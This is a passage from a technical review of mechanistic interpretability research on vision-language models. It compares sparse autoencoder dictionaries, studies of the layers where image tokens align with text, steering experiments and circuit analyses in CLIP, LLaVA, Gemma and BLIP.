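Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the rival dictionaries. They reused the CLIP ViT-B/32 dictionaries from their comparison of reconstruction errors, which all have the same total number of parameters. In the first test, they matched COCO photographs with captions by the cosine similarity of their sparse codes and measured Recall@1, the percentage of photographs for which a correct caption ranks first. The second test was zero-shot classification on ImageNet. All figures are averages over three runs.

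| Method | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| one shared autoencoder | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| shared, with Iso-Energy loss | 4.7 | 13.0 |
| shared, with group-sparse loss | 7.1 | 26.6 |
| separate autoencoders, unmatched | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | 16.0 | 25.1 |

These are low scores for CLIP. Lee and colleagues don't give results for the unmodified embeddings, but Dhimoïla and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 60% for the same model, so even the best sparse codes keep less than half of it. On COCO, Dhimoïla and colleagues measured a recall of 71%, but with only 256 candidates at a time, so that figure isn't comparable to the 16.0. Lee and colleagues must have used far more candidates, because their unmatched autoencoders, which can only perform at chance, ranked a correct caption in the top ten 0.2% of the time, about the rate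 expected by chance with several thousand candidates or more.

Matching raised recall from 0.0 to 16.0 just by renumbering the text features. As in the zero-shot test of Kaushik and colleagues, bridges don't affect the score, and a picture and its caption have to activate same-numbered features.

This makes the comparison with the plain shared autoencoder a little unfair. Lee and colleagues used millions of matching pairs to renumber the separate dictionaries but left the shared one as it was. They could have renumbered the shared autoencoder's text codes in the same way to match its image features. If recall then rose to about 16, the advantage would come from matching the features rather than from having two sets of directions. They don't report this control, which would need no new training.

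The Iso-Energy baseline also differs from the published method. Lee and colleagues used TopK selection with 32 active features for every autoencoder in the table, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching pursuit with about 20. The 4.7 therefore comes from applying the alignment loss to a different autoencoder. The reported spread between runs was also large, at 1.9 points, so the 4.7 isn't clearly worse than the plain shared version's 6.1. The group-sparse baseline, as Lee and colleagues describe it, adds only the loss and omits the random masking that Kaushik and colleagues combine it with.

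Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in other settings. Each cell below gives Recall@1 and then zero-shot accuracy.

| Setting | Shared | Iso-Energy | Group-sparse | Separate, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 16 active | 3.0 / 12.6 | 4.2 / 15.3 | 5.1 / 20.3 | 13.3 / 22.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 64 active | 9.8 / 15.0 | 9.0 / 16.3 | 11.8 / 33.0 | 11.2 / 19.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 32 active | 18.2 / 38.9 | 16.8 / 39.4 | 14.2 / 45.0 | 22.6 / 35.9 |
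| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 32 active | 8.9 / 18.7 | 9.2 / 18.9 | 10.1 / 34.3 | 21.0 / 29.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 32 active | 26.5 / 50.9 | 27.1 / 50.3 | 23.7 / 53.9 | 27.4 / 42.4 |

The large lead in retrieval disappears with 64 active features, partly because the matched dictionaries do worse than they do with 32. On OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the lead over Iso-Energy is only 0.3 points, well within the spread between runs. Lee and colleagues describe their method as having the strongest retrieval in all setups. This is true of text-to-image retrieval but not quite of image-to-text Recall@1. In classification, the group-sparse loss scores highest in every row except the first, and on both ViT-L/14 models the matched dictionaries do worse than the plain shared one.

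Results also vary by model. The plain shared autoencoder, with nothing to encourage sharing, gets a recall of 6.1 on CLIP ViT-B/32 and 26.5 on OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. Dhimoïla and colleagues also found that the standard dictionary's ρ was lowest for the first of these models and highest for the second. Larger models are better at retrieval, which explains some of the difference in recall. But the degree to which concepts split by modality may also vary, and CLIP ViT-B/32, which features heavily in this debate, could be unusually split.

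### Tests that could settle it

The third view still lacks a baseline, which would be the distance between matched features of two autoencoders trained on the same image embeddings from different seeds. If highly correlated features from those two autoencoders were almost parallel, a typical distance of 0.5 between image and text features would be strong evidence that they have different directions, but if they were also about 0.5 apart, the image-text distance would show only that autoencoders are imprecise.

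The seed experiment on SigLIP 2 is only a rough substitute for the true baseline. A stability of 0.92 corresponds to a distance of 0.08, which would make the 0.42 for baseball look large, but the distance over the whole dictionary is 0.84, and nobody has reported where the baseball features fall. Papadimitriou and colleagues also paired features by direction, which makes the distances as small as possible, while Lee and colleagues selected pairs that behave alike. For features with a correlation above 0.8, I expect the true baseline to be much closer to 0.08 than to 0.84, but this is a guess about an experiment that would take little compute.

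Dhimoïla and colleagues and Lee and colleagues have both tested whether dictionaries recover known features from artificial data. Lee and colleagues used 256-dimensional embeddings containing 2,048 concepts, of which half occur in both images and text, a quarter only in images and a quarter only in text. The two teams favour different views, but their results are compatible, because a single dictionary can do well when a concept has the same direction in images and text, and separate dictionaries do better when the directions differ. Which case CLIP resembles is still disputed, and can't be determined from data generated with either team's own equations. Training a small dual encoder on artificial scenes and captions would be a more realistic test, although researchers who knew what was in the scenes still might not know which features the encoder had learned.

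Researchers could also use real embeddings to test whether an image direction is one feature or two. In the earlier dog example, the image direction equals 0.775 times a shared "dog" direction plus 0.632 times a remainder found only in pictures. If the model has a single image direction for dogs, the remainder should be about 0.82 times as large as the shared part in every photograph of a dog. If the two parts are separate features, this ratio should vary, and some photographs should have a strong shared part and a weak remainder. The test would need many photographs because other features overlap with both directions and would blur the measurement, but it would use information that is lost in the average similarity between images and captions.

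Choosing a convenient dictionary would be less likely to make a view fit the evidence if the view were tested on its predictions about interventions on new inputs. Researchers have already tried such interventions. Dhimoïla and colleagues deleted features from COCO embeddings that were not in their autoencoders' training data, and Lee and colleagues steered COCO images using dictionaries trained on other images. But both experiments compare how well methods perform, and the rival views don't clearly predict different outcomes. Adding only the remainder from the dog example to a photograph without a dog would distinguish the views better. If dogs have a single image direction, the search results should shift towards photographs of dogs, because they all contain the remainder. If the remainder is a separate feature for some visual property, the results should shift towards photographs with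 that property, whether or not they show dogs.

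## Fourth view: image tokens are translated into the language model's space

A dual encoder can match an image and a text only at its output, but in a generative model the match can form at any layer of the language network. Image tokens, the vectors that represent the picture, might already resemble text when they enter the network, or its layers might gradually translate them into the form the language model uses for text. Researchers have placed the match anywhere from the first layer to the last third of the network, and in one model they found no match.

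Each layer changes a token's vector by adding to it:

$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + f^{\ell}$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the vector after layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ is what attention brings in from other tokens, and $f^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. The vector has the same number of entries throughout, so researchers can compare it with text vectors after any layer. The result depends heavily on which text vectors they choose.

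### The case for late translation

The main evidence comes from *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025). They connected CLIP's image network to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small 26-layer language model from Google, and trained only a linear map between the two. A linear map was enough, although the two networks were trained separately. Because the language model stayed frozen, they could reuse Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for the text-only model. These autoencoders learned their features from text, so an image token that they describe well is in a form the language model already uses.

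At each layer, Venhoff and colleagues measured the reconstruction error of the image tokens and the fraction of the dictionary that the tokens activated. To test the features' content, they discarded those active on too many inputs, took the three most active of the rest for each image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. In the early layers, the error was high, the tokens activated many features, and few descriptions matched. All three measures converged around layer 18.

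The first two measures depend on a vector's length as well as its direction. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that image tokens typically have much longer vectors than text tokens. If one vector is five times as long as another and both are reconstructed with the same proportional error, the longer one has 25 times the squared error. It also activates more features if the autoencoder keeps every score above a fixed cut-off. Some of the early mismatch could therefore come from the difference in length. The description test is less affected by length because it depends on which features are most active.

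Neo and colleagues had earlier found that image tokens match words best in late layers, using a simpler method called the logit lens. A language model's output matrix turns the last layer's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to vectors from earlier layers, in this case those of the image tokens in LLaVA 1.5. On 170 photographs with large objects, the best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33, and even at the best layer only 23.7% of the tokens covering the object gave its name. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the best layer averaged 25.1 out of 29 and the share was 6.5%. Some of the other tokens gave words more specific than the object's name, such as "diam" (the start of "diamond") on a patterned sweater.

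The logit lens uses the output matrix, so it favours late layers, where the network prepares its output. Venhoff and colleagues therefore reject it for early layers. A word it recovers may also have no effect on the answer. Neo and colleagues found numbers, possibly counts of objects, in background tokens, but removing those tokens did not change the model's description.

They also tested where the model gets its information. Replacing the tokens over an object and their immediate neighbours with an average token (33 tokens per image) made LLaVA fail on 87% of the open questions about objects that it had previously answered correctly. Replacing 40 random tokens had no effect. They then blocked attention from the object's tokens to the last position, where the model produces its answer. This had no effect in the first ten layers but reduced performance to 82% of normal in layers 15 to 24,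 so information about the object reaches the answer mostly in the middle and late layers. This would fit late translation, but the model may also need the earlier layers to process the question before it can select the relevant part of the picture.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on text activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the features learned from text, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, were also active on images. Results from a single layer can't show how this match between text and images develops with depth. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* compares layers and reports that features mixing visual and semantic content appear in the higher ones.

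### The case for early agreement

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reverse the procedure. They start from a word's vector at some layer and construct a picture whose image tokens match that vector at the same layer. If a different model recognises what the word names in the picture, the vector must have contained usable information about what that thing looks like.

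For the word "Jupiter", the method takes the vector at the word's position and subtracts the average vector of 100 other words, which leaves what is specific to Jupiter. For the picture, it subtracts the average token of a plain grey image from each image token, then takes a weighted average that favours tokens near the centre and tokens similar to the word. An optimiser starts from grey and changes the picture over 600 steps to raise the cosine similarity between the resulting word and image vectors.

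Without constraints, such an optimiser tends to find noise that exploits one model's quirks. Wybitul and colleagues therefore build the picture as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, and add random shifts and noise at each step. As a final check, they ask GPT-5 ten times what each picture shows.

The experiment covered over 100 concepts at seven of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers. When the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of animals, 70% of seasons, 50% of activities and 30% of celebrations at layer 1. Guessing among four seasons would already give 25%, so the 70% is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. When the question didn't name the category, it recognised only animals reliably, at about 45% in layer 1.

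Many of the pictures also contain written words that describe the concept. These count as a link between images and text, but they show only that the model can connect a printed word with its meaning, not that it connects the meaning with an appearance. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many successes involved such words.

A constructed picture shows that at least one image matches the word, but not that ordinary photographs do. Another test, for the words "apple" and "orange", used 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In the early and late layers of Gemma, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were closer to white noise than to either fruit, and the constructed pictures also became unrecognisable. This failure does not appear in InternVL 3 8B. When the word was compared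 with the single best-matching image token instead of the average over the picture, the right fruit again scored higher in Gemma's middle layers, but only narrowly. The method can show that a match exists but cannot rule one out, so the failure in the middle layers doesn't mean that Gemma loses the link there.

These results contradict those of Venhoff and colleagues less directly than the title suggests. Google trained Gemma 3's language network on images, whereas Venhoff and colleagues froze theirs, so training could have adapted Gemma 3's early layers to image tokens. The methods also differ in what they subtract.

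### Image tokens can match text from another layer

Venhoff and colleagues compare an image token at layer 2 with text features from layer 2. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, do not require the layers to match. They ran about three million captions through each language model and stored the word vectors from eight layers. For each image token, they then looked up the five most similar vectors across all eight layers. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five words fitted the marked part of the picture.

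They applied this method and two older ones to the same image tokens in 15 models, nine of which they built themselves from frozen encoders and language models. The averages below cover all 15 models and all the layers studied, and the last column describes the nine they built.

| Text used for comparison | Tokens with a fitting word | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| output vocabulary (logit lens) | 24% | under 25% in early layers, much higher late in most models |
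| input vocabulary | 32% | under 20% with Qwen2, 34–62% from the start with OLMo |
| words in captions, any layer | 68% | mostly 60–85% at every layer |

Image tokens seem to become like language only late in the model when read with the logit lens, but seem like language from the start when read with the caption words. The 68% is probably somewhat too high, because the judge also accepts words for things elsewhere in the picture, and all the words come from descriptions of photographs. Two larger models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, reached only 33–35%.

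Image tokens at the input are usually most similar to text vectors from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16. When Qwen2-7B is combined with SigLIP, image tokens at every layer are closest to text vectors from layer 16. Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens change very little from layer to layer.

This suggests another explanation for late convergence. If an image token enters the network resembling text representations from layer 16 and then hardly changes, a text dictionary for layer 2 will describe it badly and one for layer 16 will describe it well. The error would then fall with depth, as Venhoff and colleagues observed, because text representations move towards the image token, without any translation of the image.

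*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that image tokens "progressively converge toward the language space" in models that place them in the same sequence as the words. In models that inject visual information separately at individual layers, the image and text vectors stay apart. But the evidence is a three-dimensional projection of both sets of vectors, and they could merge in such a plot because either set moved. The text vectors may well be the ones that move, since the paper also describes image tokens as rich in meaning in the early layers, when text tokens do not yet have meaningful representations.

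An intervention could show whether the changes to image tokens affect the model's output. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) applies activation patching to PaliGemma-3B, copying image activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, the last three of the network. The model's output distribution stayed almost the same, which the paper presents as proof that image representations undergo little or no transformation. The test doesn't prove this, because the text tokens may already have received the image information they need by layer 15. If so, even badly damaged image tokens would have little effect. Patching the same activations into layer 8 would be more informative.

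Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, go further and report that performance on most standard tasks barely drops when image tokens skip the language model's MLPs and don't attend to one another. For the few tasks that do benefit from this processing, they report that image tokens can be fed directly into the middle layers. If both findings hold up, most tasks don't require the language model to translate image tokens.

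Their comparison with the input vocabulary also recovers object names in early layers where the logit lens does not. The scoring is lenient, since a name counts if it is among the top five words for any token in the picture. LLaVA 1.5 uses 576 tokens per picture, so a name can match any of up to 2,880 words. The absolute accuracies therefore mean little, but the difference between the two methods is informative.

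### One set of vectors, three depths

A small example with invented numbers shows how three measures can give different results for the same vectors. Suppose an image token for a dog is the sum of three perpendicular parts. The first is an offset that all image tokens share. The second is the direction of the word "dog" in text, assumed to be the same at every layer. The third is the output direction for "dog", which makes the model more likely to write that word. The text dictionary has features for both dog directions but none for the offset, so its squared error is the squared length of the offset.

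| Layer | Offset | Text "dog" | Output "dog" | Dictionary error | Logit-lens score for "dog" | Cosine with the word, offset removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |

The last column is the kind of comparison that Wybitul and colleagues make, and it puts the match at layer 1. The dictionary error puts it at layer 12 and the logit lens at layer 24. These three measures detect, respectively, the presence of the concept, the disappearance of the offset, and the preparation of a word for output. At layer 24 the token gains an output component and loses nothing, but the drop to 0.32 looks like a loss of agreement.

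The layer at which images and text align therefore depends on how they are compared. In Gemma 3, image tokens for many concepts contain information in a direction related to the matching word, starting at the first layer. If alignment instead means that image tokens look like ordinary text vectors from the same layer, it occurs at layer 18 in Gemma-2-2b-it.

### VISTA: training image tokens to fit a text dictionary

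If early image tokens fit text dictionaries badly, one can train them to fit better. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with a method called VISTA. As in the work of Venhoff and colleagues, only a linear projector between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model is trainable. VISTA adds a second loss to the usual one for predicting text:

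$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\left\|\text{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell) - e^\ell\right\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the loss on the text, $e^\ell$ is an image token at layer ℓ, and $\text{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell)$ is its reconstruction from the text dictionary for that layer. M is the set of the first five layers.

The models trained without the extra loss give the most important result for the depth question. In Gemma-2, Kravets and colleagues found the same late convergence as Venhoff and colleagues. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the image tokens never converged; their error stayed high through the whole network, and the features they activated rarely matched the picture. Yet with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, this model answered 76.6% of yes-or-no questions about objects correctly, the same as the Gemma-2-2B version. On GQA, a test with more complex questions,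 it scored 41.0% against Gemma's 43.5%. So a language model can use image tokens that never fit its text dictionary. However, the dictionaries for Gemma and LLaMA come from different projects, which may explain part of the difference in convergence.

With the extra loss, the error is low from the first layer in every model. This is weak evidence about how ordinary models work, because the loss directly trains for low error. The projector could also lower the error partly by shrinking the image token vectors. The descriptions of the active features are better evidence, since no part of the loss compares them with the picture. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, the rate at which these descriptions matched the picture roughly tripled.

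Fitting the text dictionary does not reliably improve performance, and models can use images without it. GQA accuracy rose from 41.0% to 51.6% with DINOv2 and LLaMA, but fell from 49.6% to 44.2% with CLIP and Gemma-2-9B.

Kravets and colleagues also used text features for steering. In 100 photographs, they selected the tokens covering an object. In the first three layers, they then either subtracted the direction of that object's text feature or added the direction of another object's. The model's description scored 2 if it reflected the change without invented details, 1 if it reflected the change but included invented details, and 0 if it did not reflect the change. The table gives mean scores with Gemma-2-2B.

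| Image encoder | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The loss doesn't reward steerability, yet after the DINOv2 model is trained with it, a direction learned from text can turn a cat into a dog in the model's description of a photograph. However, this result applies to a model that VISTA has changed. With CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, the extra loss made steering slightly worse. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to poor localisation. The token that most strongly activates an object's feature lies within the object's outline box 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% with CLIP.

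The ordinary projectors may have scored low because the experiment added every direction at the same strength, 10. If their token vectors are much longer than those from VISTA, the same addition changes them proportionally less. The low scores therefore don't necessarily show that early image tokens don't use text directions. Scaling the strength to the length of each token vector would make the comparison fair.

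### Over-alignment: when image tokens become too much like text

In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that too close a match between image tokens and text causes hallucinations, or descriptions of objects that are not in the picture. They computed the principal components of caption tokens, the directions along which these vectors vary most. The leading components were nearly the same for different collections of text, so Saini and colleagues take them to represent general statistics of language more than particular content.

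They then measured how much of an image token's length lies along the text components. The share was high in the early and middle layers, and dropped considerably when they left out the leading components. This can be consistent with late convergence, even though it looks like another contradiction. A token scores high here if it lies within the space that text occupies, but it fits a sparse text dictionary well only if it is also close to a sum of a few text features.

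To test whether the leading components cause errors, they removed them from the image tokens:

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

Here v is the image token, m is the average text vector, and $k_1$ to $k_k$ are the leading components. The table shows percentages before and after, without retraining.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of mentioned objects | Real objects mentioned | Yes-or-no score |
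|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 → 29.8 | 10.4 → 8.2 | 67.1 → 67.5 | 87.3 → 88.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.8 → 45.6 | 15.8 → 13.0 | 77.9 → 75.1 | 82.8 → 83.8 |

Errors fell in both models. In LLaVA, the captions also mentioned fewer real objects, so a little of the improvement may come from captions that mention less overall. Saini and colleagues also looked at pictures of dining tables without the people, cups or bottles that often accompany them in text. After the removal, the model mentioned these absent objects less than half as often, on average.

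The intervention therefore helps, but the reason is less certain. By the formula, the component of v′ along each removed direction is m · kᵢ, the average for text, for every image token. The procedure therefore removes the variation between image tokens along these directions rather than moving the tokens away from text. This variation may be harmful for reasons unrelated to language, for example because a few dominant directions distort attention. Removing equally dominant directions computed from image tokens would help to distinguish the two explanations. The best competing method for LLaVA, which leaves these directions in place, also reduced the share of captions with invented objects to 46.4%.

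Saini and colleagues also report that linear classifiers identify objects more accurately from the image tokens after the removal, at every layer. The removal can't have added information, because a linear classifier on the original vectors could ignore the removed directions and make the same predictions. It only makes the information easier for a regularised classifier to find. The removal also makes the information easier to read with the logit lens. In late layers, patches that had given "a" or "by" gave words such as "doorway" and "refrigerator" after the removal. A few dominant directions can hide the words that Neo and colleagues were looking for, which is one more reason to distrust the depth at which those words first become readable.

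### What would settle the depth question

The studies disagree partly because they use different models, so a first step would be to apply every measure to the same model. The one that Venhoff and colleagues built is a good candidate because its weights are public, text dictionaries exist for all 26 layers, and both the synthesis method and the caption search could be run on it. The measurements would have to control for the length of the tokens and report results with and without the shared offset. Images of noise would show how much of the convergence happens regardless of content.

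The views predict different results for steering at each layer. Suppose a researcher replaces the text direction for "dog" with the one for "cat" in the image tokens of dog photographs, scaled to the tokens' length. If the network translates image tokens late, text directions from the same layer should start to work only around layer 18. If image and text representations match from the start, these directions should work at layer 1. If image tokens at every layer resemble the network's middle-layer representations of text, directions from layer 12 or 16 should work when added at layer 1, while those from layer 1 should fail.

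Steering can also fail in late layers because the information about the dog has already reached the answer. Blocking attention to the dog's tokens layer by layer, on the same photographs, would show when that happens. One could test whether changes to the image tokens after layer 1 matter by holding the tokens at their layer-1 values through all later layers and seeing which questions the model can no longer answer.

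## Fifth view: circuits produce the link

On the fifth view, an explanation of the link has to name a circuit: the components that compute a representation, the components that use it, and the connections between them. Even if researchers agreed that CLIP has an image feature and a text feature for dogs, and agreed on their directions, they still wouldn't know how the pixels of a dog activate the image feature, or whether anything later in the network depends on it. One model might recognise dogs by their ears and another by their collars, but if both activated a dog feature on the same photographs, their lists of matching features would look the same.

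In a generative model, a circuit can run from the image tokens to the output word. In a dual encoder, a circuit has to stop at the embedding, so the link comes from two separate circuits, and training has made their outputs similar.

Early circuit work treated attention heads and MLPs as the components. (An attention layer has several heads, and each moves information between tokens in its own pattern.) Newer work uses features instead.

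### Causal tracing in BLIP and LLaVA

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a causal tracing tool for BLIP, an older model that answers questions about pictures. BLIP has a question encoder, whose word tokens collect image information through cross-attention, and a decoder that writes the answer. Palit and colleagues ran the model once normally and once with random noise multiplied into all 577 image vectors, so that the answer came out wrong. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal vector from the normal run. The score for that vector is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

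$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the right answer has a probability of 0.80 normally, 0.10 with noise and 0.45 after the restoration, the score is 0.35/0.70, or 0.5.

On 200 questions about colour, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder had much effect. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process pictures and words separately until the end, or that the last layers may override what earlier ones contribute. The design of the experiment favours the second explanation, because later layers of the question encoder also read the noisy image, so a word vector restored early soon picks up the noise again.

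The use of noise also affected the results. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with pairs of natural photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model has to choose between the two words, and patching shows which components carry the difference. BLIP's middle MLP layers had large effects with these pairs, whereas only the last MLP layers did with noise. Pairs made by editing a photograph with an image generator gave much the same pattern as the natural pairs, so the earlier result was probably due more to the noise than to how BLIP works.

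Golovanevsky and colleagues then looked for attention heads that had a large effect in all three of their datasets. BLIP has three such heads. One links a word to the image patches that show the object it names, another directs attention away from those patches, and the third reduces attention to a few uninformative patches that would otherwise dominate. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both images and text had only the third function, and they conclude that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not ground words in the picture.

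That conclusion goes too far. For BLIP they inspected attention from the answer word to the picture, but for LLaVA they inspected attention from the end of the prompt, which could easily miss a head that links the word "puppy" to the puppy in the picture. They also list a dozen LLaVA heads that mattered only when the image changed, but they did not interpret the attention of these heads, which seem the most likely to do the grounding.

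Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, used a similar method with pictures that differ in an object's colour or relative size. They patched the parts before the language decoder and found that BLIP's cross-attention and LLaVA's projector had the largest effects. The LLaVA result is close to inevitable, because all image information enters the language model through the projector, and restoring the projector's whole output restores all of that information. A component can have a large patching effect because information has to pass through it, even if it computes nothing important.

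### The same task as a picture and as text

A model that links images and text might use the same components to count bananas in a photograph as to count the word "banana" in a list. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, using Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They prepared image and text versions of five tasks: counting objects, adding two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

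Nikankin and colleagues defined a component as a single attention head or MLP neuron at a particular position in the prompt. A model has too many of these to patch one by one, so they estimated each component's effect from gradients and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then tested the resulting circuit by replacing all activations outside it with those from a prompt with a different answer. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains, measured relative to a model with every component replaced. For example, if the full model prefers the right answer by 6 points, the fully replaced model prefers the wrong one by 4, and the circuit alone prefers the right one by 4, then the circuit preserves 8 of the 10 points and its faithfulness is 80%. They used the smallest circuit that passed 80%.

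Gradient estimates can be inaccurate. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared them with real patching in two models that control robots and found close agreement in only one. This is less of a problem for Nikankin and colleagues because their faithfulness test uses real replacements. The test shows that the chosen components are nearly enough for the task, although the estimates may have missed others that would also have been enough.

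They split each circuit by position: the data (the picture or its text version), the question, and the last token, where the model produces its answer. The overlap in the table is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, corrected for chance. The last column shows how faithfulness changed when they gave one circuit the other's components at those positions.

| Position | Overlap between image and text circuits | Faithfulness after a swap |
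|---|---|---|
| data | about 0% | falls to the level of random components |
| question | 12% | stays high |
| last token | 38% | stays high |

The average overlap is 18%, but this measure understates how much the circuits share. Before the correction for chance, two 100-component circuits have an overlap of 12% if they share about 21 components, and 38% if they share 55. Circuits of different sizes can't reach 100%. The text circuits contain 7% of all components on average and the image circuits 15%. At those sizes, a text circuit that lay entirely inside an image circuit would have an overlap of only 47%.

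A swap changes which components stay active on a prompt, without moving activations from one prompt to the other. For example, when the model gets the text version, the question components from the image circuit stay active in place of those found only in the text circuit. Faithfulness stays high, so either set of components works. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model has separate components with the same function.

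Alternatively, many sets of components may be enough for each task, and the ranking picks one of them somewhat arbitrarily. Two text circuits found from different prompts might then also overlap poorly, and their overlap would be a better baseline than random components. Some evidence suggests that the lower parts of such rankings are fragile. When Elluru and colleagues compressed BLIP and LLaVA by storing weights in 4 bits, accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points. The 25 most important components still overlapped by 76% to 80% with those of the original model, but the 25 least important overlapped by 12% to 16%.

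At the data positions, by contrast, the two circuits differ in function as well as in components. This suggests that the model first processes images differently from text, then applies a common function at the question tokens. Nikankin and colleagues think that the image representations become similar to text too late for the model to make full use of them. For each image token, they measured the highest cosine similarity to any token of the matching text at the same layer. The average rises slowly with depth and becomes high only after the image information has already reached the question tokens.

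To test this, they ran each image prompt twice. They stored the image tokens from a layer in the second half of the network during the first run, then inserted them at a layer in the first half during the second. This back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average, about 32% of the gap between the image and text versions. The gain was only 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on facts about people and landmarks, but 17.8 points for Pixtral on the mood of a scene.

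These figures are for the best choice of layers. A 28-layer model allows nearly 600 combinations of source, target and number of layers moved, so the best result will look good partly by luck. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied back-patching to the text prompts, and the gain was smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. If they searched as many combinations for text, neither luck nor the extra computation explains most of the benefit.

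The result fits badly with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image tokens hardly change from layer to layer. If the changes were unimportant, putting late tokens into early layers would achieve little. But the changes need not make the tokens more like text to be useful. Image tokens also collect information from the rest of the picture as they pass through the layers, and this could help with counting or judging a mood.

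### Attention heads in CLIP

For dual encoders, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image embedding into the contributions of individual components. They used versions of CLIP whose image network is a transformer. As in a language model, each layer adds to a token's vector, and the embedding is the final vector of one special token, projected into the joint space. Leaving aside normalisation, which they treat separately, the embedding of image I is

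$$M(I) = P z^{0} + \sum_{l,h,i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_{l} P\,m^{l}$$

Here $z^0$ is the starting vector of the special token, P is the projection, and $m^l$ is the output of the MLP in layer l. The term $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head h in layer l contributes from image patch i. Every term is a vector in the joint space, so it has a dot product with the embedding of any caption. These dot products add up to the dot product between the photograph's embedding and the caption's, so one can compute how much of the total a particular head contributed from a particular patch.

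Most of these terms have little effect on accuracy. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over ImageNet, a large model's (ViT-L) accuracy in recognising objects fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same to the attention layers also made little difference until they reached the last four.

The researchers labelled the heads in those four layers with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts from 3,498 sentences describing images and picks the one whose direction explains the most variation in a head's output. It then removes that direction and repeats the search on what is left. One head's top sentences were about the number of things in an image, such as "Image with six subjects". Other heads' top sentences were about shapes, colours or places. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that 60 sentences could describe,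 and averaged out the rest, accuracy was still 72.8%. But the labels depend on which sentences are available. After seeing the first patterns, the researchers had ChatGPT write more sentences of the same kinds. Adding sentences about colours, for example, makes a head more likely to get a colour label.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the labels on the Waterbirds dataset, which shows water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. Models often judge the bird by its background, so the researchers averaged out the heads labelled as tracking locations. For comparison, they averaged out ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. The table gives the original accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, and the change in percentage points after averaging out each set of heads.

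| Image network | Original accuracy | Change, location heads | Change, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | +11.9 | +6.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | +25.2 | +10.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | +6.1 | −0.2 |

The location heads do better than the random ones in all three networks, so their labels are informative. But for ViT-L, random heads account for 10 of the 25 points gained, and for the other two networks the location heads beat random heads by only 5 or 6 points.

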